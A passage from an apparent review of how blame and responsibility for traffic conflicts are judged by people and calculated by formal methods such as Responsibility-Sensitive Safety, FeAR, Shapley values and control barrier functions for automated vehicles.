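The driver may get most of the blame even when the car gives almost no warning. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) described a car that drives itself without trouble for a long time, meets a situation it can't handle, and asks its driver to take over at once. The driver doesn't, and the car crashes. Each of 250 participants read one of five versions, in which the driver was attentive, looking for a podcast, wondering what to have for dinner, reading the news, or daydreaming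 about a holiday. On a 100-point scale, participants held the driver about 65 points more responsible than the car and 56 points more responsible than its manufacturer.

Participants recognised that the distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed them about 10 points more than the attentive driver. Whether the distraction was deliberate, and whether it lasted seconds or minutes, made no significant difference.

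Participants blamed the driver even though the driver could do little by the end, which seems to conflict with the finding that people go easier on someone who had no chance to know about a danger. Participants' written comments help explain this. According to *Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?* (Young, 2022), many thought the driver should have expected the automation to fail, and some noted that the driver had chosen to use such a car. They were blaming the driver for an earlier lapse in supervision. Beckers and colleagues reply that people are bad at supervising automation for long periods, so it is doubtful that the driver could have done much better earlier either.

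A recognised duty may lead people to assign responsibility even to someone who isn't driving. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at a Japanese fire station about ambulances whose crews would not need to touch the wheel or pedals. When asked who would be most responsible for a crash on a non-emergency trip, 21 chose the crew on board, 8 the driving system or its manufacturer, and 5 the fire department. The sample is small and comes from one station, but most respondents assigned responsibility to people in their own line of work.

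### When the machine drives alone

Other experimenters tell one group of participants that a human was driving and another group that a machine was, then compare the two groups' ratings. Participants in these experiments usually rate the machine more harshly.

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, expected the kind of difficulty to affect how much people blamed machines compared with humans. Machines should be good at quick calculation but poor at handling anything new, such as a stationary vehicle that the car can pass only by illegally crossing the central line. In the second of their two studies, 317 people read about drivers who made mistakes in simple, novel or complex situations. Blame averaged about 73 out of 100 for simple situations, 61 for novel ones and 47 for complex ones, so participants did make allowances for difficulty.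 But they blamed machines slightly more than humans, both overall and in novel situations. The 198 people in the first study had also blamed machines slightly more overall.

One possible reason is that people expect more of a machine. Franklin and colleagues think their data count against this, because participants thought a mistake was more likely when a machine was driving. But participants answered after reading five stories in which the driver made a mistake and crashed, so their answers may not reflect what they expected beforehand.

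The Cardiff experiments better support a version of this idea in which people expect different skills of humans and machines. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) analysed the ratings of the same 206 people in more detail. Participants blamed the machine more in five of the six emergencies, but blamed the human more in the sixth, where pedestrians step out from in front of a stopped bus. The researchers suspected that people expect a human driver to realise that passengers who have just got off a bus may cross the road.

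They tested this on 200 new participants by varying the warning signs. In one story, a pedestrian at the kerb either faces the road and looks both ways before stepping out, or faces away from it and steps out backwards. Participants blamed the human driver more when the warning signs were strong and the machine more when they were weak. The interaction was small (η² = 0.02, p = 0.032), but it fits the bus result. At the merge, people might expect an automated A to react instantly if B swerves, and a human A to notice sooner that B's driver doesn't intend to let anyone in.

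In the 2026 experiments, people blamed the machine more than the human whether the vehicle broke traffic law or stayed in its lane. When it crossed double solid lines, blame averaged 4.54 for the machine and 3.86 for the human. In a third experiment, with 171 people, the vehicle stayed in its lane and braked or waited, sometimes with bad results, and the machine again got more blame (η² = 0.04). If people simply wanted machines to obey the rules, they should have been more forgiving of a machine that stayed in its lane.

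People can blame a machine more than a human driver even when someone else is partly at fault. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Hong in which people blamed the driver of a car that hit a jaywalking pedestrian more if the driver was an AI. People still take the other party's actions into account. In the stories where crossing the line was legal, participants on average blamed the reversing driver more than the vehicle that crossed, whether that vehicle's driver was a human or a machine.

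### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the comparisons participants had to make. Awad and colleagues put a human and a machine in the same car, so participants could excuse one by blaming the other. In most of the experiments where the machine was blamed more, it was driving alone, with no human driver to share the blame.

The second study by Awad and colleagues allows a direct comparison between cars with one driver and cars with shared control. A human driving alone who hit the pedestrian got 76 points, and so did a machine driving alone. When the machine shared control with a human and both made a mistake, the machine's score fell to 60 as the main driver and 49 as the monitor, while the human's stayed above 70 in both roles. So the same public could blame a machine as much as a human, or somewhat more, when it drives alone, and still blame it less when a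 human supervises it.

Blame also depends on whether both the human and the machine made a mistake. When only the monitor did, people blamed the monitor, whether human or machine, so the result that humans get more blame applies to cases where both fail, such as the Tesla crash. A person who has no part in the driving can still be blamed. When the fully automated car hit the pedestrian, participants gave the person inside about 30 points of blame.

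Some differences in blame may come from how experimenters describe the two drivers. Liu and Du (2021) found that people blamed the machine more, but Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues point out that the story attributed the machine's crash to a "malfunction" and the human's to "inattentiveness". People may judge a faulty product and an inattentive person differently for reasons that have little to do with driving.

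### Human verdicts as data

An engineer who wants a metric to match human judgment has to fit it to human verdicts, which reflect all these influences. Suppose people watch 1,000 recorded merges, half of which end in a collision, and score how much B's driver is to blame. If they judge as the Cardiff participants did when crossing the line was legal, the same driving will score about 3.9 after a collision and 2.2 after a near miss. A model trained on the whole recordings can learn to add nearly two points whenever the cars collide. A model trained only on the seconds before the outcome will predict about 3 for both. If the engineer uses only crash records, the model will learn the higher score, and an automated car that uses it before merging will treat every close call as if it had ended in a collision.

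Asking more people averages out random disagreement, but it doesn't remove influences that push most people the same way. The engineer can reduce some of these influences by stopping each recording before the outcome, showing the video instead of describing it, and asking for ratings instead of a single cause. Motive is harder to control, because viewers will guess why B's driver sped up even if nobody tells them.

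Hiding whether a human or a machine was driving would make people's verdicts more uniform, but it would also remove information they may have good reason to consider. If they expect quicker reactions from a machine and better anticipation from a human, a metric fitted to verdicts on human drivers will incorrectly predict how they would judge an automated car. The engineer would need separate sets of verdicts for human drivers and automated cars, and probably a third for cars in which a human supervises the machine.

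Those verdicts may also go out of date. Awad and colleagues collected their first ratings in 2017, when few people had ridden in an automated car, and they ask whether the pattern will change as these cars become familiar.

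## How can responsibility for a traffic conflict be calculated afterwards?

An investigator can keep many of these influences out by calculating responsibility from a recording of each vehicle's position and speed, which doesn't include a driver's reason for hurrying or a reporter's choice of words. But the investigator still has to assume what each driver could or should have done instead, and that assumption often determines the result.

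### How close each driver came to being decisive

The simplest calculation is the counterfactual test, but it gives only a yes or no answer, and it fails when no single change would have prevented the conflict. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) instead measures responsibility by degree.

Chockler and Halpern use an election as an example. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters was decisive, because the candidate would have lost if any one of them had switched. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result, but it would be strange to conclude that nobody was responsible. Chockler and Halpern therefore count the fewest other votes that would have to change before a given vote became decisive. If that number is N, the voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1). In the 6–5 win N is 0, so each supporter's degree is 1. In the 11–0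 win five others would have to switch first, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

At the merge, both drivers have a degree of responsibility of 1 if each driver could have prevented the collision alone. If both were speeding so badly that the cars would have missed each other only if both had slowed down, each has a degree of 1/2, because each driver becomes decisive only once the other has changed. The two degrees don't have to add up to 1.

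Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility, defining an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility given what it knew before acting. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and nobody knows which rifle holds the only live bullet. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. An investigator can also calculate blame from what the agent should have known, which would raise the blame of a driver who changed lanes without checking the mirror.

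The idea has some support from psychology. It predicted how people assign responsibility within groups better than a simple counterfactual model did, according to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

Applying it to traffic is harder. A voter in a two-way race has one obvious alternative, but B could have braked gently, braked hard or changed lanes at any of several moments, so someone has to choose which alternatives count. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers a refined definition of causation that takes account of what is normal, but someone still has to define normal driving.

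### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) interpreted the legal duty of care as a set of formulas, which they called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The duty requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The three worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye and wanted a safety standard that engineers could prove a car meets. No car can be guaranteed never to be in a crash, because a car hemmed in on all sides can't stop the others from hitting it, so RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes one.

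RSS is built around a safe following distance. Suppose B is behind A in the same lane. In the worst case that RSS allows for, A suddenly brakes hard, while B speeds up for a moment before reacting and then brakes only moderately. The safe distance is the smallest gap at which B still stops without hitting A:

d = v_B ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_B + a ρ)² / (2 b_B) − v_A² / (2 b_A)

Here v_B and v_A are the speeds of B and A, ρ is B's response time, and a is B's maximum acceleration during that time. b_B is B's minimum deceleration afterwards, and b_A is A's maximum deceleration. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

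Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, so those used here are only illustrative. Both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). B takes 1 second to respond, might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². A might brake at 8 m/s². B covers 26 metres while responding and another 91 while braking, and A stops in 39 metres. The safe distance is 26 + 91 − 39, or about 78 metres.

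If the gap is shorter than this, the situation is dangerous and B must make what RSS calls a proper response. During the response time, B may do anything except accelerate by more than a. After that, B must brake by at least b_B until the gap is safe again. A must not brake harder than b_A. If the cars collide, whoever failed to make the proper response is responsible.

Cars in neighbouring lanes also have a safe sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous only if both the lengthwise and sideways distances are too short. What a driver must then do depends on which distance became too short last. Two cars driving side by side are already too close lengthwise, so if one drifts towards the other, the drifting driver has to stop moving sideways. Under RSS, a driver who cuts in recklessly is therefore at fault, even if the other car then hits them from behind.

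Ramps and junctions also need a priority rule. B's lane has the right of way at the merge, so the situation counts as safe while A can still stop before entering that lane. Once A can no longer stop, the situation is safe only if A is far enough ahead for B to brake behind it. With the values above, A may join 100 metres ahead of B, and B must then brake if the gap falls below 78 metres. If A joins only 40 metres ahead, A should have braked on the ramp and would be responsible for a collision.

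That verdict can reverse if B is automated, even if nobody drives differently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest that an automated car could have a shorter response time and stronger minimum braking than a human driver. If B responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², the safe distance falls to about 30 metres. A was then entitled to join 40 metres ahead, and B was responsible for keeping the gap safe. A's driver may be unable to tell whether B is automated.

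Under either set of values, A may join in a way that makes B slow down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a stricter rule that would let a driver change lanes only if no one else was disturbed. They rejected it because a car that drove this way would block traffic in most societies. RSS therefore assigns no fault for ordinary pushiness. Whether that is too lenient depends on where one thinks assertive driving becomes aggressive, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that this depends on what a particular society accepts.

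Drivers also have to make up for other people's mistakes when they can. If A cuts in too close, B has to brake or steer to avoid the crash, as long as this doesn't breach B's obligations to anyone else. If B could have done so and didn't, both drivers have failed to respond properly. RSS has no formula for dividing the responsibility between them.

RSS offers a proof that there would be no crashes if every driver kept to its rules. Two cars have to get too close before they can collide, and at the moment they become too close, the gap is by definition just large enough for a proper response to keep them apart. They therefore don't collide before the situation is safe again or the rear car has stopped, and the same argument applies the next time they get too close. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a computer theorem prover to check this reasoning for cars following one another and proved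 that they never collide if they follow the rules.

The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If A brakes harder than b_A, B can respond properly and still hit A. A regulator could guard against this by assuming much stronger braking, but in the extreme case B would have to treat A as if it were standing still. The safe distance in the example would then grow from 78 metres to 117, and traffic could no longer flow normally.

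George and colleagues object instead that rules of this kind don't explicitly account for causation. Suppose B follows A too closely and brakes too late, but A brakes so hard that B would have hit it even from the proper distance. B has broken the rule, even though following it would not have prevented the collision.

### Replaying the crash with a competent driver

A simulation can test whether better driving would have prevented a crash. The investigator keeps one vehicle's recorded path fixed, replaces the other vehicle's driver with a model of a competent driver, called the reference driver, and runs the encounter again. If the crash no longer happens, the original driver should have avoided it. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping already uses this kind of comparison.

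*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to test driving software. The reference driver follows the software's path and can only slow down. In the main model, the driver reacts 0.75 seconds after first recognising the danger. Its braking then builds up quickly, to 4 m/s² if that is enough and to at most 6 m/s² in an emergency.

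Suppose the software is driving B at 25 metres per second when A pulls in front at 15, and B hits A. The gap closes at 10 metres per second, so it shrinks by 7.5 metres before the reference driver starts to brake. Including those 7.5 metres, the reference driver needs about 18 metres to match A's speed with full braking, or about 22 with gentle braking. If A pulled in 25 metres ahead, the reference driver would have avoided the crash comfortably, so the crash counts against the software. At 12 metres, the reference driver would have hit A too, so the engineers learn little about their software from the crash.

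Calculating responsibility matters because engineers often look for weaknesses in driving systems by letting a simulated vehicle provoke crashes, and a sufficiently aggressive vehicle can make any driver crash. Xiao and colleagues found that their main reference driver could have avoided only 7.3% of the crashes produced by STRIVE, an earlier program of this kind. They trained their own simulated vehicle to approach in a more sustained and physically plausible way. It produced 408 crashes with a research planner on city streets, and the reference driver could have avoided 88.7% of them.

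They repeated the check with two other reference drivers, one from Japan's car manufacturers' association and one that brakes according to RSS. They also moved the hostile vehicle to other kinds of road without retraining it. The table gives the percentage of crashes that each reference driver avoided:

| Where the crashes happened | UN model | Japanese model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets in Boston and Singapore | 88.7 | 79.7 | 97.1 |
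| Chinese highways | 76.4 | 63.8 | 80.9 |
| A German roundabout | 57.5 | 52.0 | 70.7 |

On the city streets, all three reference drivers avoided 73.8% of the crashes, none avoided 2.2%, and only one or two avoided the remaining 24%. In that last group, the verdict depends on which of these competent drivers the investigator picks. Xiao and colleagues treat these as borderline cases worth reporting, which seems right, but an insurer or a court would have to pick one reference driver.

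The lower figures for the roundabout probably reflect a limit of the method. All three reference drivers respond only by braking, so they do best when one car is following another. Many conflicts at a roundabout come from the side, where steering may help more. Swerving might have prevented some of the crashes that braking did not, so the 88.7% is a minimum, at least in the simulation.

Keeping A's path fixed is also a strong assumption. A real driver who saw B slow down might merge faster, or hesitate and stop halfway across the line. The longer the replay continues after B first behaves differently, the less reason there is to think A would have done the same.

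The replay also doesn't examine A's conduct. If A barged in recklessly but B's software had just enough room to stop, the crash counts against the software. This is useful to engineers who want to know what to fix. Anyone who wants to apportion fault would need a second replay with a competent driver in A's place, and could easily find that both drivers should have avoided the crash. Both could then be fully responsible, as with Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility.

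### Counting the options a driver takes away

Both methods so far judge a collision, but A can also hinder B without one. Another metric is based on how many safe options one agent takes from another, so it covers such cases too. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) first proposed it in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*. They had human drivers in mind, who may not know RSS's proper response or be able to carry it out.

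The metric, FeAR for short, needs a comparison. A voter can stay at home, but a moving car can't do nothing, because carrying on and stopping both affect the cars around it. George and colleagues therefore give each agent a default move that it is supposed to make, which they call the *move de rigueur*. A's responsibility towards B is then:

FeAR = (safe moves B would have had under A's default − safe moves B has) / safe moves B would have had under A's default

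For example, a drop from 10 safe moves to 4 gives a score of 0.6. If A left B with no safe moves, the score would be 1, and A would be completely responsible for B's situation. A negative score means that A gave B more room than expected, which George and colleagues call courteous.

The definition adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and it limits scores to between −1 and 1. Taking away safe moves and adding the same number can produce scores of different sizes. If B would have had 4 safe moves and A's courtesy raises this to 10, the formula gives −1.5, which becomes −1. If A instead reduces B's safe moves from 10 to 4, the score is 0.6.

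George and colleagues tested the metric on a grid, where each agent can stay put or move up to four cells in any of four directions. In one case, car 1 is behind car 2 in a single lane and moves forward by one cell, which leaves car 2 with 5 safe moves. The score depends on what car 1 was supposed to do:

| Car 1's default move | Car 2's safe moves under that default | Car 1's score |
|---|---|---|
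| Stay put | 6 | 0.17 (assertive) |
| Move forward one cell | 5 | 0 |
| Move forward two cells | 4 | −0.25 (courteous) |

The driving is the same in every row. If the default is to wait, as in a queue, edging forward crowds the car in front. If the default is to keep moving briskly, the same move leaves that car more space than it had a right to expect. The default therefore brings the norm into the calculation, and whoever sets it decides whether car 1 was pushy or polite. George and colleagues require only that the defaults be consistent, meaning that nobody would collide if everyone followed them.

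Unlike the Cardiff participants' verdicts, the score doesn't depend on the outcome. In another case, a car is caught at an intersection between one car coming up behind and another crossing ahead. Depending on how it moves, it hits the car behind, the crossing car or neither. In all three outcomes, the car behind has a responsibility score of 0.7 towards the middle car, and the crossing car has a score of 0.6. These scores add up to 1.3, so they aren't shares of a total either. If the crossing car stays back, the score of the car behind falls to 0.4, even though the car behind behaves the same way.

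A companion score measures how much freedom an agent has left, given everyone else's combined moves. A score of 1 means the agent has at least as many safe moves as it would if all the others followed their defaults, and 0 means the others have left it none. The score could help assess cases where a driver swerves to avoid one car and hits another, because it indicates how much choice the driver had.

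In the 2025 version, George and colleagues replace the number of safe moves with an area, since real drivers don't choose between 17 moves on a grid. A move becomes an acceleration of a certain strength and direction, held constant for a short time. The program divides all possible accelerations into small blocks and traces where each block would take the vehicle. It marks a block as safe only if nothing in it leads to a collision, then adds up the safe blocks. The rest of the formula stays the same. The simplest default move is to keep one's current speed and direction, but George and colleagues suggest that a model such as RSS could supply the default. FeAR would then depend on RSS's assumptions about proper driving and the parameter values that regulators choose for it.

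FeAR treats all safe moves as equally likely, so if A's merge leaves B with 4 of 10 options, the score is 0.6 whether those four are gentle adjustments or different kinds of emergency stop. The metric also covers only a single moment, so a driver who has blocked B for the last ten seconds gets the same score for the same move as one who arrived a moment ago.

Probst and colleagues, who developed metrics for robots among pedestrians, instead add up the conflict over the whole encounter. At each moment, they predict how closely two agents would pass if both kept their current speed and direction. If the agents would move straight into each other, this counts as a full conflict of 1, and if they would just miss, it counts as 0. For two agents, each with a radius of half a metre, a predicted distance of 25 centimetres between their centres gives 0.75. The conflict counts for more as the moment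 of closest approach gets nearer.

The program then recalculates the conflict as if one of the agents had not just changed its movement. An agent gets Responsibility, which here means credit for defusing the conflict, if its change reduced the conflict, and Engagement if its change made the conflict worse. The program assigns whatever neither agent accounts for to "time". When two simulated agents walked straight into each other, it assigned all the Responsibility to time, because neither agent had done anything to prevent the collision.

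The default here is to continue as before, which works less well for driving than it may appear to. If A swerves into B's path, A correctly receives Engagement. But a driver who has been heading for a collision from the start and never reacts receives none, because that driver never departed from the default. A pedestrian who slows down while a robot approaches from behind receives some Engagement, although Probst and colleagues don't think she should have to watch for what is behind her.

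### Dividing responsibility among those who could have prevented it

None of the scores so far divides responsibility for a crash into shares. Chockler and Halpern noted that this can be a drawback. The only voter in a 1–0 election and each winning voter in a 100–99 election all have a degree of responsibility of 1, although any of the hundred could reasonably say that they share responsibility with the others. They mention work on a version that would use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. *Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the Shapley value to crashes.

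The calculation starts with the drivers behaving as they actually did, so the probability of a crash is 1. It then switches the drivers, one at a time, to the safest driving available to them, and attributes any resulting fall in the probability to the driver who switched. Because the order of the switches affects the results, the method averages over all possible orders, then scales the results to add up to 1.

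Suppose A could have prevented the crash but B could not. The probability of a crash then falls from 1 to 0 when A switches, whether A switches before or after B. B's switch never changes the probability, so A's share of the responsibility is 1 and B's is 0.

If either driver, A or B, could have prevented the conflict alone, whoever changes behavior first gets all the credit, because the other has nothing left to prevent. A goes first in one of the two orders and B in the other, so each gets 0.5 on average.

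The result is also 0.5 each if the drivers could have prevented the crash only by both driving differently, since all the credit then goes to whoever switches second. Chockler and Halpern's measure distinguishes these two situations, and the Shapley value doesn't:

| What would have prevented the crash | Chockler and Halpern (A, B) | Shapley value (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| A driving differently | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
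| Either one driving differently | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Only both driving differently | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The difference could matter to an engineer, because fixing one car's software is enough to prevent the crash if either driver could have prevented it alone, but not if both needed to act differently.

Niu and colleagues tried the method on three types of crash from a US government catalogue, which they recreated in a driving simulator. They divided each road into 8 to 12 cells, each as long as a car and as wide as a lane, and allowed vehicles to go forward, move diagonally left or right, or stop. In the first crash, a car hits a pedestrian standing in the road while another car drives alongside. The car that hits the pedestrian gets a responsibility share of 1, because it could have stopped no matter what the other car did.

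In the second, a car making a U-turn collides with an oncoming motorcycle, and each gets 0.5. Niu and colleagues explain this in two ways that don't quite match. They write that the two would have had to cooperate to avoid the collision, but also that the car could have prevented it alone by waiting. The table gives equal shares both when the two had to cooperate and when either could have prevented the collision alone, so we can't tell from the 0.5 which explanation is right.

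In the third crash, a car leaves a petrol station, tries to merge onto a highway, and collides with a truck that is staying in its lane. The car gets a responsibility score of 1 and the truck gets 0, because in the simulation the truck had no alternative to driving on. A real truck driver could have tried to brake. If the model had allowed the truck to stop, and stopping would have prevented the crash, each would have got 0.5. The result therefore comes from the list of moves that the researchers allowed the truck, and averaging over the possible orders adds nothing to it. It may well still be fair to hold the car fully responsible, since it was joining the highway.

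To calculate responsibility for a crash, Niu and colleagues change the drivers' moves at one time step and assume that everyone drives as safely as possible from then on. They repeat this for every step and add up the results. In their simulations, where vehicles always do what their drivers intend, the whole score oddly comes from the single step at which the crash became inevitable. A dangerous move before that step adds nothing to the score because the drivers could still have avoided the crash afterwards, and no move after that step makes any difference.

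Suppose A cuts into B's lane and leaves B just enough room to brake. B doesn't brake, and by then A can't get out of the way. A's merge adds nothing to A's score because B could still have prevented the conflict one step later, so B gets a share of 1 and A gets 0. Under RSS, A would be responsible if the gap was shorter than the safe distance, and B probably would be too, for not making up for A's mistake. FeAR would give A a high score at the moment of the merge if the default was to wait.

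The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. The crash with three vehicles took 88 seconds to analyse, while those with two took 3 seconds or less. Niu and colleagues propose a shortcut, which is to first find the drivers who could have reduced the risk by changing only their own move, and then divide responsibility among them. This should work well when most vehicles are far from the crash. But if the drivers could have prevented the crash only by acting together, no single change reduces the risk, so nobody is assigned responsibility. Chockler and Halpern's measure was meant to solve this problem, which also arises in the 11–0 election.

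Niu and colleagues acknowledge that their score leaves out the law and the conventions of the road, and that it doesn't yet handle pile-ups in which one car's sudden braking sets off a chain of collisions. Adding the conventions would mean deciding which of the physically possible alternatives a driver was obliged to take. B could nearly always have braked earlier, and a score based only on what was possible can't distinguish a driver who neglected a duty from one who only failed to be courteous.

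## How can the sharing of responsibility be learned from human driving?

Most of the calculations so far need someone to specify what each driver was supposed to do, whether as a proper response, a reference driver or a default move. Recordings of human driving could supply this instead. If drivers joining from a particular ramp nearly always wait while the cars already in the lane hold their speed, an engineer might infer that the joining driver has most of the responsibility for avoiding a collision, without specifying that rule in advance.

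Cosner, Chen and colleagues proposed one method for estimating this burden, and Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung proposed another. Both methods describe safety with a control barrier function and use γ to represent each driver's share, but a high γ means more responsibility in the first method and less in the second.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, b, turns a traffic situation into a number that is zero or higher when the situation is safe and negative when it isn't. Suppose two cars meet head-on in a lane too narrow for them to pass. Car 1 is at position 0 and car 2 is at position 2, in units of ten metres, and their centres must stay at least one unit apart. A suitable function is:

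b = (x₁ − x₂)² − 1

At these positions b is 3. It would be 0 if the cars were exactly one unit apart, and negative if they were closer.

Cars that start braking only when b reaches 0 will overshoot, so the method also limits how fast b may fall:

db/dt ≥ −α(b)

Here α is a function that rises with b and equals zero when b does. The simplest choice is α(b) = b. Then b may fall by at most 3 per second when it is 3, by 1 per second when it is 1, and not at all when it is 0. The cars can approach each other quickly while they are far apart, but must slow down as they get closer. If they always approach as fast as the rule allows, b drops from 3 to 1.1 after one second and 0.4 after two, and never reaches 0.

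*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays inside a safe region exactly when b isn't falling at the region's edge. Some earlier methods for controlled systems required that b never fall anywhere, which would stop the two cars from approaching each other. The newer condition lets them approach. If noise or a modelling error pushes the system slightly outside the safe region, the condition also requires b to rise until the system is safe again.

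The condition becomes a limit on the cars' speeds. Let u₁ and u₂ be the two speeds, with car 1 driving in the positive direction and car 2 in the negative direction. At these positions b changes at a rate of −4(u₁ − u₂), and it may fall by at most 3 per second, so safety requires:

u₁ − u₂ ≤ 0.75

The left side is the speed at which the gap closes. If each car were alone, car 1 would drive at 1 and car 2 at −1, which are their desired controls. The gap would then close at 2, so together the cars have to reduce the closing speed by 1.25.

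This example assumes a driver can change speed instantly. Real drivers control acceleration and steering, which take a moment to affect the car's position. Cosner and colleagues account for this delay by calculating b from where the cars would be over the next second. Remy and colleagues add a second limit of the same kind on how quickly the first one is used up.

### Safety filters

A safety filter takes the control that a driver or planner proposes and changes it as little as possible to satisfy the limit. If car 2 were parked, the limit on car 1's speed would be 0.75. A filter would reduce a proposed speed of 1 to 0.75 and leave a proposed speed of 0.5 unchanged. This calculation is usually a quadratic program, which minimises a squared change subject to linear limits. A computer can solve it many times a second. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*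 (2016) demonstrates the approach on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

Filters based on control barrier functions also work on much faster machines. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one on a modified F-16 fighter jet. Their filter blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre instead of solving a quadratic program, and the manoeuvre gets more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the aircraft stayed within its limits on altitude, acceleration and location, even when the pilot tried to exceed them.

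The jet's filter had only one pilot to correct. When two cars meet, the safety condition limits their closing speed but doesn't determine which car slows down. Car 1 could stop while car 2 continues at 0.75, both could drive at 0.375, or car 2 could keep its full speed of 1 while car 1 reverses at 0.25. All three are equally safe by this measure, so choosing between them requires some way to share responsibility.

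### A minimum contribution from each driver

A cautious engineer could avoid the question by assuming the other driver will do the worst thing possible. If each car can drive at speeds up to 1 in either direction, car 1 has to allow for car 2 approaching at full speed, so to be safe it must reverse at 0.25 or faster. If car 2 follows the same rule, it reverses too, and neither car gets through.

Recordings of human driving can make the assumed worst case less extreme. In *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) used highway recordings to learn which manoeuvres drivers use to avoid collisions. They assumed that reasonable drivers don't put themselves in positions where a crash is unavoidable. The resulting safety measure was less conservative than other common ones, but it is still based on the worst move within the learned range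 and doesn't assign each driver a share of the responsibility for avoiding a collision.

Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, give each driver a separate limit:

(effect of driver i's control on b) + (1/N) × (α(b) + drift) − γᵢ ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which the driver's own control raises or lowers b. Drift is the rate at which b would change if nobody applied control, as when two cars coast towards each other. Together, α(b) and drift give the total room for manoeuvre, which the formula divides equally among N drivers. N is usually 2 because Cosner and colleagues apply the limit to one pair of vehicles at a time. The last term, γᵢ, adjusts the equal split. A driver with a positive γ must contribute more than an equal share to safety, and one with a negative γ may contribute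 less.

In the head-on example there is no drift, because a car with a speed of zero stays where it is. The room for manoeuvre is 3, so each driver gets 1.5:

Car 1: −4u₁ + 1.5 − γ₁ ≥ 0

Car 2: 4u₂ + 1.5 − γ₂ ≥ 0

If γ₁ and γ₂ are both zero, each car may drive at up to 0.375. If γ₁ is +1.5 and γ₂ is −1.5, car 1 has to stop and car 2 may drive at up to 0.75.

To show that the cars stay safe, add the two limits together. The result is that db/dt + α(b) is at least as large as the sum of the γ's. As long as that sum isn't negative, db/dt + α(b) isn't negative either, so the original safety condition holds even though neither driver knows what control the other will apply. If the sum could be negative, both drivers could keep to their limits and still collide. For example, with γ's of −1.5 each, both could drive at 0.75, and the gap would close twice as fast as is safe.

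The guarantee also depends on every driver keeping to the limit for their share of responsibility, and an automated car controls only itself. Suppose car 1 is automated and drives at 0.75 on the assumption that car 2 will stop. Car 2's driver assumes responsibility is shared equally and drives at 0.375. The gap closes at 1.125, above the safe 0.75, although each car is within the limit for its assumed share.

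In the earlier paper *Responsibility-associated Multi-agent Collision Avoidance with Social Preferences*, Lyu, Luo and Dolan (2022) also combined control barrier functions with responsibility shares. They tested their method on tasks that included a simulated highway merge. They derived the shares from social preferences, meaning how selfish each agent is relative to the others. Cosner and colleagues object that nobody can assign preferences to the human drivers an automated car meets.

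They also changed the mathematics, because Lyu and colleagues multiply the room for manoeuvre by each driver's share, which works only for systems that stay still when nobody controls them. With moving cars, a larger share gives a driver more freedom when there is room for manoeuvre. But when the cars are coasting towards a collision, the room is negative, and a driver with a larger share has to do more to avoid it. They add γ instead, so it means the same thing in both cases.

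### Did the driver brake by choice or by need?

To learn γ from recordings, Cosner and colleagues first calculate how much each driver contributed to safety at each moment. This contribution, cᵢ, is the sum of the first two terms in the driver's limit. The limit requires cᵢ to be at least γᵢ, so γ is the minimum contribution expected of a driver in that situation. A neural network estimates γ from an image of the road layout and the two vehicles' positions, speeds and headings.

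Training adjusts the network to make the following loss as small as possible:

Loss = ‖γ‖ + λ₁ Σ max(γᵢ − cᵢ, 0) + λ₂ Σ max(−(γ₁ + … + γ_N), 0) − λ₃ Σ γᵢ

The first term favours shares close to an even split. The second penalises assigning drivers a larger share than they contributed, on the assumption that recorded driving is mostly acceptable. The third penalises shares that add up to less than zero, which would undermine the safety argument. The last term rewards higher values of γ. Cosner and colleagues set λ₁ to 1, λ₂ to 10 and λ₃ to 0.01.

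They added the last term because a recording doesn't show why a driver acted. If B brakes at the merge, it may be making room for A, or it may be slowing for the next exit, as it would on an empty road. The braking is evidence of a duty towards A only in the first case.

This identifiability problem affects any attempt to infer rules from behaviour. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that different combinations of goals and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Researchers therefore usually assume they know the goals, then look for the smallest set of constraints that explains what people did.

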